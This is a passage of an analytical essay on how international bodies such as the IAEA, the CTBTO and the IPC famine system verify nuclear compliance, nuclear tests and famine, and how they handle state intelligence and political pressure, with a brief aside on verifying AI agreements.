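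They proved the declaration wrong, but they couldn't show where the rest of the evidence was. American satellite photographs pointed to two suspected waste sites near the Yongbyon reactor as the likely location. North Korea had covered one of them with earth and trees. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session and won its support for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

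The Board reported the case to the Security Council, and the United States opened direct talks. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production with inspectors monitoring, and the freeze lasted eight years. The deal collapsed after US officials accused the country in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, tested a bomb in 2006, and never allowed the special inspection the agency had requested.

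### Natanz, and whose uranium it was

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. US officials said they had already been watching the site. That December a private research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published satellite images of the site. When IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei visited in February 2003, he found a large enrichment plant under construction.

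Inspectors established that Iran had broken the rules by testing centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, with material it had not declared. Building the facility in secret was not itself a violation, because the reporting rule that applied to Iran at the time required a country to send the agency a facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The agency's samples also contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which raised suspicions that Iran had made it. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. The agency compared them with samples from Pakistani equipment and concluded in 2005 that the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation. Outsiders had found a site that inspectors had missed, and the inspectors then largely cleared Iran of a more serious accusation.

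The exposure changed what governments did, though slowly. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment for a time. The Board found Iran non-compliant in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006. Iran resumed enrichment anyway, and a 2015 agreement later limited it in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018. That same year, Israel announced that its agents had stolen Iran's archive of past weapons work, and it shared the contents with the agency. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the agency's new investigation of undeclared material to 2019. Inspectors sampled sites Iran had never declared and found traces of uranium at several.

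### The Niger documents

In 2002 the US and British governments said Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on letters that showed Niger agreeing to sell Iraq uranium, and on Iraqi attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which US officials said were for centrifuges. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November.

The agency asked for the letters and received them from the United States in February 2003. According to VOA, it compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. The forgers had made crude errors, including names and titles that did not match the people in office at the time. Democracy Now!'s *US UK Relied on Forged Document* repeats an American official's admission that "we fell for it."

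ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the letters were not authentic. He also reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for enrichment, according to the UN record of the meeting. The agency judged that Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. Warrick (2003), in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*, noted that President Bush had said in two major speeches that the tubes were for enrichment.

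Some of the agency's criticism did not surprise officials in Washington, where politicians had been more confident than some of their own analysts. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo written four days after the criticism, accepted that the letters were not authentic and recorded that the United States had expressed concern about them when it handed them over.

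The agency's work did not stop the invasion, which began on 20 March 2003, but it gave governments that opposed the war a technical argument to cite in public. A few days before the invasion, Vice-President Dick Cheney dismissed ElBaradei's finding as wrong and reminded viewers that the agency had underestimated Iraq before, as it had in the 1980s. This time the finding was correct. In July the White House conceded that Bush should not have used the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address. In September, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, Iraqi scientists confirmed that the country had had no nuclear weapons programme for over a decade, and an American-led search later found none.

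### Syria: a verdict after the bombing

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Israeli and American intelligence had concluded that it contained a nearly finished reactor, suited to making plutonium and built with North Korean help. They did not give the IAEA their evidence until April 2008. ElBaradei complained that inspectors could have checked the claim at the site if they had known about it before the attack.

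By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs, but Syria refused a second visit. The agency spent the next three years comparing the samples with satellite images, purchase records and the layout of the destroyed building. In May 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board declared Syria non-compliant that June.

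The finding changed little, since the reactor no longer existed and the Security Council took no action. The finding did give governments that distrusted Israel and the United States an independent reason to believe them. But Mayhew writes that it rested largely on American intelligence and added to some members' unease about how the agency used such information.

### Does intelligence make the agency a tool?

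Few countries can find a hidden enrichment plant, and those that can will share what suits them. The United States and Israel supplied much of the evidence against Syria and Iran. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. An agency that follows such leads will spend more of its time investigating its informants' rivals, even if every lead is accurate.

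There is a bad precedent for inspectors working with national intelligence agencies. In the 1990s, a UN commission separate from the IAEA searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It accepted technical help from the United States, and American agencies used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders for their own purposes. This damaged the case for inspections when it became public in 1999.

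The agency replies that it corroborates intelligence before using it. Its 2014 document also says that staff may not take instructions from governments. The Niger letters are the best evidence for this defence, because the agency rejected them two weeks before the Iraq war even though they came from its largest contributor.

Corroboration works well against false tips but poorly against selective ones, because the agency can't check evidence it never receives. The Syrian case shows how easily a government can keep a discovery to itself until it has acted. Commercial satellites make the agency less dependent on governments because it can look at any country it chooses, but they show only what is above ground. Monitoring AI would involve the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six ways of checking compliance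 and warns that third parties find such intelligence harder to verify.

### The fight over the state-level concept

Members' unease about intelligence came into the open in 2012, in a dispute over how the agency decides where to inspect. Traditionally, inspectors followed much the same checklist at every facility of a given type, so a country with many reactors took up a lot of their time whatever its record. Under the state-level concept, the agency looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, works out how the country could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrates on the most plausible routes. By 2014 the agency had drawn up tailored plans for 53 states, all of which had already received its broadest finding of compliance.

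Russia was among the most vocal critics and accused the Secretariat of making decisions "behind closed doors". Some delegations feared that biased intelligence would drive the inspections. Mayhew attributes part of the trouble to poor communication. The term "state-level concept" dated from 2004, but a 2010 speech by the head of safeguards made a gradual change sound new. Critics also took the phrase "information-driven safeguards" to mean that intelligence would drive safeguards, and the agency dropped it after 2011.

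The director general's first written explanation, in 2013, drew an angry response. The Secretariat then invited questions from all members, held six technical meetings, and produced the much longer 2014 document. This document limits the Secretariat to six factors when tailoring inspections to a country, including the country's technical capabilities and how well it cooperates, and creates no new rights or obligations. Several vocal critics received it well, although Mayhew found that the concept was still being debated years later.

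The critics had a point, because a checklist leaves little room for favouritism, even though it wastes effort. Tailored plans require judgement, and since they are internal documents, countries can't compare their treatment with their neighbours'. But a checklist that covers only declared facilities would again miss a hidden programme like Iraq's. Publishing more of the reasoning would reassure honest countries, but it would also show cheats which routes the agency watches least.

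### Iran since June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the agency reported on its inquiries into Iran's undeclared nuclear work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the report contained clear evidence of past violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran non-compliant. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

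Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not prove that a country has a secret weapons programme. She cites reports that Israel timed its attack to the Board's resolution and used the resolution as a justification. The vote was hardly the only cause, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November. American intelligence also did not support the most alarming reading of the finding. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and President Trump said in June that she was wrong.

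Earlier criticism from the Board also had unwelcome effects. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that Iran responded to a Board resolution in November 2024 by announcing it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%.

After the June attacks, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the deal on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, but they had to stop when the United States and Israel began a second round of attacks on 28 February 2026.

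According to Grossi's report of 4 June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had since gained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Six days later the Board adopted a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board noted that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 even about material that Iran had previously declared. A year after finding Iran non-compliant, the Board had still not decided when to send the Security Council the formal report that should follow such a finding.

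The standoff continued into November 2026, when Reuters reported that, according to its newest report, the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At the Board meeting that followed, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran also complained about an American reward for information on its nuclear programme (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

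Iran's argument is stronger than its critics usually admit, because a list of nuclear sites given to inspectors can also serve as a list of targets. Seven of the declared facilities affected by the attacks had contained nuclear material. But Israel and the United States already knew about the main sites, and secrecy has not protected Iran from attack. Iran's safeguards agreement also remains in force and has no exception for war.

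### What satellites can't replace

Since the inspectors left, the agency has tried to follow events through commercial satellite images. In February 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran declined. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that inspectors did not know what the activity was. In March the images showed damage to the entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy-water plant.

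Satellites cannot measure how much uranium Iran has. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the war began, containing about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February that the agency and Western powers believed most of it was intact. But the containers are small enough to move by car, and Iran had announced as the bombing began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity of such uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked the stock for seventeen months.

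The missing plant at Isfahan shows the limits of outside analysis. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it inside the tunnel complex, and diplomats have told Reuters they believe the same. They may well be right, but the IAEA can't confirm it without entering the complex.

Renewed access would not fully restore the agency's knowledge of Iran's program. Inspectors could weigh whatever uranium Iran showed them, but if some were missing, they would have to work out whether the bombs had buried it or someone had taken it. Centrifuges would be harder to account for. In February 2021, four years before the war, the agency lost access to the workshops that make them, so it has no recent baseline to check against.

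American and Israeli intelligence can fill some of these gaps with intercepted messages and human sources. But both countries are parties to the war, and their claims have not always been consistent. Within days of the American strikes in June 2025, Trump said they had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites, while a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated they had set the programme back only a few months. Inspectors could have examined the damage and tried to account for the uranium, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites.

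## The nuclear test ban: shared measurements, with the verdict left to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) records explosions but leaves governments to decide whether any of them was a nuclear test. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Of its 187 signatories, 178 have ratified it, but it is still not in force. The organisation is therefore formally a preparatory commission, although its monitoring network has been running for more than two decades.

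### What the network records and who receives it

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when it is complete, and the CTBTO had certified 307 of them by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). The full network includes 170 seismic stations that measure vibrations in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations that pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations that pick up air-pressure waves too low for people to hear. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of these stations are also meant to detect radioactive gases such as xenon. Sixteen laboratories analyse the samples. Radioactivity is the strongest evidence that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion can shake the ground in much the same way.

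Countries own and operate the stations they host, under the organisation's supervision. The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers match signals from different places to estimate when and where each event happened. Analysts then correct the results and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin.

The treaty, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires the organisation to give every member all its data, raw and processed, and to share its methods with any member that asks. Countries can set up national data centres to do their own analysis and add readings from their own instruments, so a government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can reanalyse the raw data itself. Norway's national data centre is NORSAR, a seismology foundation.

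### North Korea's test of September 2017

North Korea set off its sixth and largest nuclear device under a mountain at Punggye-ri on 3 September 2017, at 03:30 UTC. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, which put the magnitude at 5.8. Member states got the station data immediately, the first automatic analysis about an hour later, and more refined versions within four and six hours.

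The reviewed bulletin came out on 5 September. It used signals from 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station, and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres. Further analysis had raised the magnitude to 6.1. The organisation said only that the event was consistent with a man-made explosion. Its head at the time, Lassina Zerbo, told reporters on the day of the test, "We try not to speculate whether it's a hydrogen bomb or not" (Reuters' *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events* (2017)).

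Governments did not wait for the bulletin. Japan's foreign minister declared the event a nuclear test the same day, North Korea announced it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the UN Security Council tightened sanctions eight days later.

The CTBTO had said that it could classify North Korea's biggest test as nuclear only if its stations detected radioactivity. They never did, so by the organisation's own standard the explosion remains unclassified, though no government seriously doubts that it was nuclear. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* describes two earlier North Korean tests after which its stations did detect radioactive xenon. In 2006 the xenon reached Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 km away, two weeks after the test, and in 2013 stations in Japan and Russia detected it after nearly two months.

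Governments disagreed much more about the size of the bomb. American and Chinese agencies measured a magnitude of 6.3 and Japan's weather agency 6.1, according to The Diplomat's *North Korea Carries Out Sixth Nuclear Test of Claimed Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb* (2017). Small differences in magnitude become large differences in explosive yield. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* gives the usual formula:

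magnitude = 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + k

The value of k depends on the rock at the test site. North Korea had published no reliable yields from which to calculate it, so NORSAR used 4.3, the value for a Russian test site. A magnitude of 6.1 then gives a yield of 10^((6.1 − 4.3) / 0.75), or about 250 kilotons. The first magnitude estimate of 5.8 would have given 100 kilotons, so a correction of 0.3 multiplies the estimated yield by two and a half.

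Japan's defence ministry used the magnitude reported by the test-ban organization in Vienna and raised its yield estimate twice, from 70 kilotons to 120 (Dawn) and then to 160 (South China Morning Post, *North Korea nuke test 10 times bigger than Hiroshima*). South Korea's weather agency estimated 50 to 60 kilotons (CSIS, *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test*, 2017). A later study that took the local geology into account agreed with NORSAR's estimate of 250 kilotons (AGU, *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*). These differences didn't affect the sanctions, because the political question was whether North Korea had tested at all.

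### What an inspection would require

Once the treaty is in force, any member can request an inspection of a suspected test site. It can base the request on the network's data, on lawfully obtained intelligence from its own national technical means, or on both. The organisation's director-general then asks the accused country to provide an explanation within 72 hours.

An Executive Council of 51 members has 96 hours from the request to decide whether to approve an inspection. Approval needs 30 votes in favour, more than a simple majority, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The IAEA Board's June 2025 vote against Iran would have fallen just short of the same proportion, 30 out of 51. If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The accused country may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty but may not refuse entry.

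No inspection can happen until the treaty takes effect, because the council that would vote on it does not exist yet and no country is bound to admit inspectors. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, and the United States have never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine countries can prevent inspections everywhere by not ratifying, including in countries that ratified decades ago.

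### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy shakes the surrounding rock.

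His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details on 17 February. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, so it too had an interest in how the event was judged.

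The CTBTO replied twice. On the day of the accusation, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this (CTBTO (2026)). After Yeaw gave the exact minute, the CTBTO said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The statements are compatible, because the network can reliably identify nuclear explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, and these events were far smaller. But a reader of the first statement might well have thought the CTBTO was clearing China.

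NORSAR examined the signal independently and found that its compressional waves, which push and pull rock along their path, were strong relative to its shear waves, which move rock sideways. Explosions tend to show this pattern, but so do some earthquakes, especially when only one good station recorded them. NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that the evidence was not strong or conclusive and that "we can't really confirm or deny" a nuclear test.

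The pair of events doesn't establish whether there was an explosion either. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two closely spaced jolts can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from ordinary earthquakes. The coordinates the CTBTO published for the two events are nearly 60 km apart, but this is only slight evidence against a collapse because the locations of such weak events are so uncertain.

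### Why the size makes it undecidable

NORSAR's formula gives a yield of roughly 9 tonnes of TNT for magnitude 2.75, although it was meant for much larger explosions. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, similarly told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the signal.

If the explosion was decoupled, the bomb could have been much larger. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which put the reduction in apparent yield at a factor of 70 for the best recorded case, in salt, and 20 to 40 for hard rock like that at Lop Nur. An apparent yield of nine tonnes in hard rock could therefore mean an actual yield of 180 to 360 tonnes. Experiments with chemical explosives in ordinary tunnels found a factor of about 5 to 10, which would mean 45 to 90 tonnes. Yeaw himself said that the seismic data could not show how big the explosion was, according to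 a report carried by Jewish World Review. The event could also have been an earthquake.

The treaty makes this harder because it bans even the smallest explosion that involves a self-sustaining chain reaction, and no seismic network can check a limit of zero. Tests below the network's threshold can also help weapons designers. The National Academies judged that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield devices, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs.

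Better analysis could lower the detection threshold. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of the network's data by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events in the same area. The official bulletin listed only one event there in that period, at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, more than an hour after the alleged test at 09:18. Kitov's method found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts would still have to confirm these candidates, and their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test, from news reports, so he did not try to match a candidate to its time.

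Other evidence has not helped so far. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found that the images neither supported nor disproved the claim. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). It may help with the next suspicious signal, but it can't provide a second good recording of the 2020 signal.

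### Data without a verdict

Because the CTBTO leaves the verdict to states, China and the United States have less reason to fight over its staff. They are the two largest contributors on the UN scale, which the treaty uses to set members' dues. If the organisation had to rule on the June 2020 event, both would have a strong interest in who wrote the ruling. A friendly official in Vienna could do little for either of them now, because other governments already have the recording from Makanchi and can publish their own analysis, as NORSAR did.

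Host countries can still interfere with data before it reaches Vienna. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile range released radiation, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing such data was voluntary. But seismic and infrasound stations had already recorded the blast, and a country draws attention to itself by switching off its sensors at such a moment.

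The organisation also keeps some power that governments might want to control, because its procedures determine which signals count as events. Kitov writes that in earlier trials his method increased the number of events in the bulletin by 50% to 70%, and that all the added events met the official criteria after analysts reviewed them. A government that wanted small tests to go unnoticed would gain more from blocking such an upgrade than from disputing any single finding.

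Sharing data also doesn't give every country the means to interpret them. Even Japan, which has excellent seismologists, based its 2017 yield estimates on the CTBTO's magnitude. A country with no seismologists has to rely on the organisation's cautious wording or an ally's interpretation. By 17 February no other government had confirmed the American claim, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). But no recognised body had rejected it either, so American officials could keep citing it as a reason to test while China kept calling it a fabrication.

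The lack of inspections contributed more to this than the decision to separate data from verdict. An organisation that had to rule on the June 2020 event could only have said that it didn't know, or gone beyond its evidence. But even inspections would have needed a prompt accusation. The United States made its accusation public after five and a half years, by which time the short-lived gases that inspectors look for would have decayed, though inspectors could still have searched for a cavity.

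National governments probably hold the best remaining evidence. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers whose data could settle the matter, but outsiders have almost no access to the data. The treaty allows members to contribute readings from such stations but does not require them to. The United States may hold intercepted messages or air samples from 2020, but its officials had not said whether it did.

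Analysts can also come under pressure. In July, Novak (2026, *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini*) reported that China had accused the American seismologist Youlin Chen of espionage in a case centred on his research, and that Chen could face life in prison or execution.

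## Famine monitoring: a common scale and an independent early-warning service

To measure hunger, somebody has to examine children and ask families what they ate. Two organisations use this evidence to rate the severity of hunger on the same scale. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC, unrelated to the climate panel) refers to both the scale and the partnership of UN agencies, charities and governments that runs it. Most governments and newspapers treat its famine findings as official. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 and still funds, belongs to the partnership but has its own analysts and publishes its own forecasts.

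### Five phases and three thresholds

The scale sorts areas into five phases. The figures below come mostly from explainers by the IPC (2025) and USAID (2023), the US aid agency that funded FEWS NET until the agency closed.

| Phase | Households | Acute malnutrition in young children | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | More than 80% in Phase 1 | Below 5% | Below 1 |
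| 2 Stressed | At least 20% in Phase 2 or worse | 5–10% | Below 1 |
| 3 Crisis | At least 20% in Phase 3 or worse | 10–15% | Below 1 |
| 4 Emergency | At least 20% in Phase 4 or worse | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5 Famine | At least 20% in Phase 5 | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area is in famine only if it meets all three conditions in the last row. A household can be in Phase 5 even if its area is not in famine, and the IPC calls this Catastrophe. The death threshold counts deaths from hunger and disease but not from wounds. In a city of half a million people, the threshold is 100 deaths a day.

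Analysts seldom have good data on all three thresholds in war zones. If they have clear evidence that an area has passed two, and other information suggests that it has passed the third, they can classify it as in famine "with reasonable evidence".

### Who reaches the verdict

In most countries, a technical working group classifies the severity of hunger by consensus. Government officials often sit on the group with UN agencies and charities, and often chair it. This gives the analysts access to official data and makes it awkward for the government to reject the result, but it also lets the government help decide its own country's classification. Governments are often reluctant to admit to a famine because they fear losing investment, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

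A working group can't settle a famine finding alone. When an analysis points to famine, or the analysts can't agree, the Famine Review Committee checks whether the evidence supports the classification. UN officials quoted in Global Issues' *IPC Officially Declares Famine; More than Half a Million Starving in Gaza* (2025) describe the committee as independent quality control. That description is mostly fair, since in August 2025 the committee had six outside experts on hunger and nutrition, four established and two new, but two of the IPC's own managers chaired it.

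FEWS NET doesn't need a working group's agreement. According to Kent's *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*, it tracks drought, harvests, food prices and other indicators in more than 30 countries and projects where food crises will emerge over the next eight months. But the IPC's rules require the committee to review any famine finding before release, including one from FEWS NET.

FEWS NET and the IPC Famine Review Committee disagreed in May 2024, when FEWS NET concluded that northern Gaza had been in famine in April. The committee questioned its analysts, received a revised version and rejected it within two weeks. Much of the dispute was about food supplies, according to the committee's *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024). FEWS NET estimated that aid had covered 59–63% of the calories people needed that month. It had left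 out commercial deliveries and the flour and other supplies that the World Food Programme sent to bakeries. The committee calculated that commercial deliveries would raise the range to 75–109%, or to 157% on a higher estimate. It accepted that the poorest people might not be able to buy this food, but did not accept that nobody could.

The committee said it could not tell whether there was a famine because it lacked data. FEWS NET then published its own report, *Gaza Strip Targeted Analysis (May 31, 2024)* (2024), and described famine as "possible" in the rest of the title. So FEWS NET remained free to publish but softened its verdict. Later in June, after another analysis with newer data, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) found that the evidence did not indicate famine.

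### Tigray, 2021

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. In June 2021 an IPC analysis put 353,000 people there and in neighbouring areas in Phase 5, the most anywhere since Somalia's famine of 2011. Ethiopia's government refused to endorse the analysis. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said famine had already begun, but the IPC's Famine Review Committee warned only of a risk of famine if the fighting got worse or aid could not get through.

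Most aid then stopped reaching Tigray. The government cut the region off from banking, telephones and most supplies. The IPC published no further classification of Tigray before the war ended in November 2022, and FEWS NET kept reporting from outside but did not classify a famine either. Lowcock later said Ethiopian officials had succeeded in slowing down a declaration. Researchers at Ghent University estimated in 2022 that 150,000 to 200,000 people had starved. That estimate is uncertain, partly because few people could collect data there at the time.

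### Sudan, 2024–25

FEWS NET was more useful in Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been fighting since April 2023. In March 2024 and again in May, it warned of a risk of famine (FEWS NET, 2024). In June the Sudanese working group, which a government official chaired, listed 14 areas at risk. FEWS NET went further and concluded that Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, had already passed the famine thresholds.

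The committee examined both analyses and confirmed famine in Zamzam on 1 August, as IPC's *Famine in Sudan* reports. It had evidence that the camp had passed two of the three famine thresholds, those for malnutrition and deaths, according to ABC News' *Famine conditions in Sudan's North Darfur are likely to continue through October*. The committee suspected similar conditions in two nearby camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, but lacked the data to decide. Sudan's government denied that there was a famine.

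On 23 December 2024 the government suspended its participation in the IPC and accused it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. The committee published its next findings the following day. It identified famine in five areas, including both camps on which it had reached no conclusion in August, and expected famine to spread to five more by May 2025. In November 2025 it found famine in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli.

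The IPC kept reporting after Sudan withdrew because aid agencies supplied much of the evidence and no government has a veto over the committee. At the IPCC, by contrast, a few governments can hold up a publication date for years. Even after withdrawing, the Sudanese government could still refuse visas and travel permits to the people who collect the IPC's data.

The IPC was still classifying Sudan in May 2026, when it counted nearly 19.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse (WFP, FAO and UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026)). Of these, 135,000 were in Phase 5 (Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026)). An IPC alert in October cited a survey that found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished in two South Darfur camps (allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026)).

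### Gaza, August 2025

The committee reviewed Gaza five times in under two years, more often than any other crisis. It found a risk of famine in December 2023 and called famine imminent in March 2024. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* reports that more aid then arrived for some months, but deliveries fell again late in 2024 and Israel blockaded aid in March 2025. On 22 August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded with reasonable evidence that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine. It expected two more governorates to follow by the end of September. The IPC estimated that 514,000 people were in famine.

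Israel demanded a retraction, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. It also threatened to urge the IPC's donors to stop their funding, according to *Israel threatens to target UN hunger monitor's funding over 'fabricated' famine report* (Freiberg, 2025). *Politics Disguised as Science* (COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), published that September, set out Israel's technical case. COGAT is the Israeli military body that controls the entry of goods and aid workers into Gaza.

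Much of the argument concerns the use of arm measurements to assess malnutrition. Surveyors normally compare children's weight with their height, and the famine threshold is then 30% of children malnourished. No such data existed for Gaza, so the committee used upper-arm measurements, for which the IPC's manual sets a threshold of 15%. A rate above 15% can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, and analysts have to use other evidence to decide between them. The committee cited nine surveys in the Middle East in which weight-for-height had identified about 1.9 times as much malnutrition as arm measurements. At that ratio, the 30% threshold is equivalent to roughly 16% by arm measurement. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same research, which gives a threshold of 23%.

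Israel also accused the IPC of changing its rules. Alex de Waal, a scholar of famine, told the BBC that this was false (Thomas, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*). In its fullest reply, *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), the IPC Famine Review Committee adds that it had used the 15% threshold for Gaza since March 2024, and that four of its five reviews had not led to a Phase 5 classification for malnutrition. These facts and the committee's rejection of FEWS NET's famine finding are good answers to the charge of bias. But the committee also concedes that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results.

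The choice of threshold matters less than whether malnutrition was rising. By the committee's estimate, the rate in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks. At that pace it would climb from 15% to 23% in two and a half weeks, so Israel's threshold would only have delayed the finding. But Israel also disputes the rise, pointing out that the average for all of July, from data on more than 15,700 children, was 12.2%. That average doesn't rule out the rise, because a rate that doubled from 8% to 16% over the month would average less than 12%. Checking for a rise requires comparing the two halves of July, and Israel says they show no increase unless one accepts dates that were later changed for the largest group of children. The committee replies that the database keeps changing because clinics upload records late, and that the differences did not affect the results.

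Israel also objected that many of the children were in hospitals or feeding programmes, where one would expect to find malnutrition. The committee thinks its data more likely understated the problem, because many of these children were receiving extra food and screeners often skipped children already in treatment. Both biases are plausible, and only a random survey could show which was larger. Aid organisations had planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

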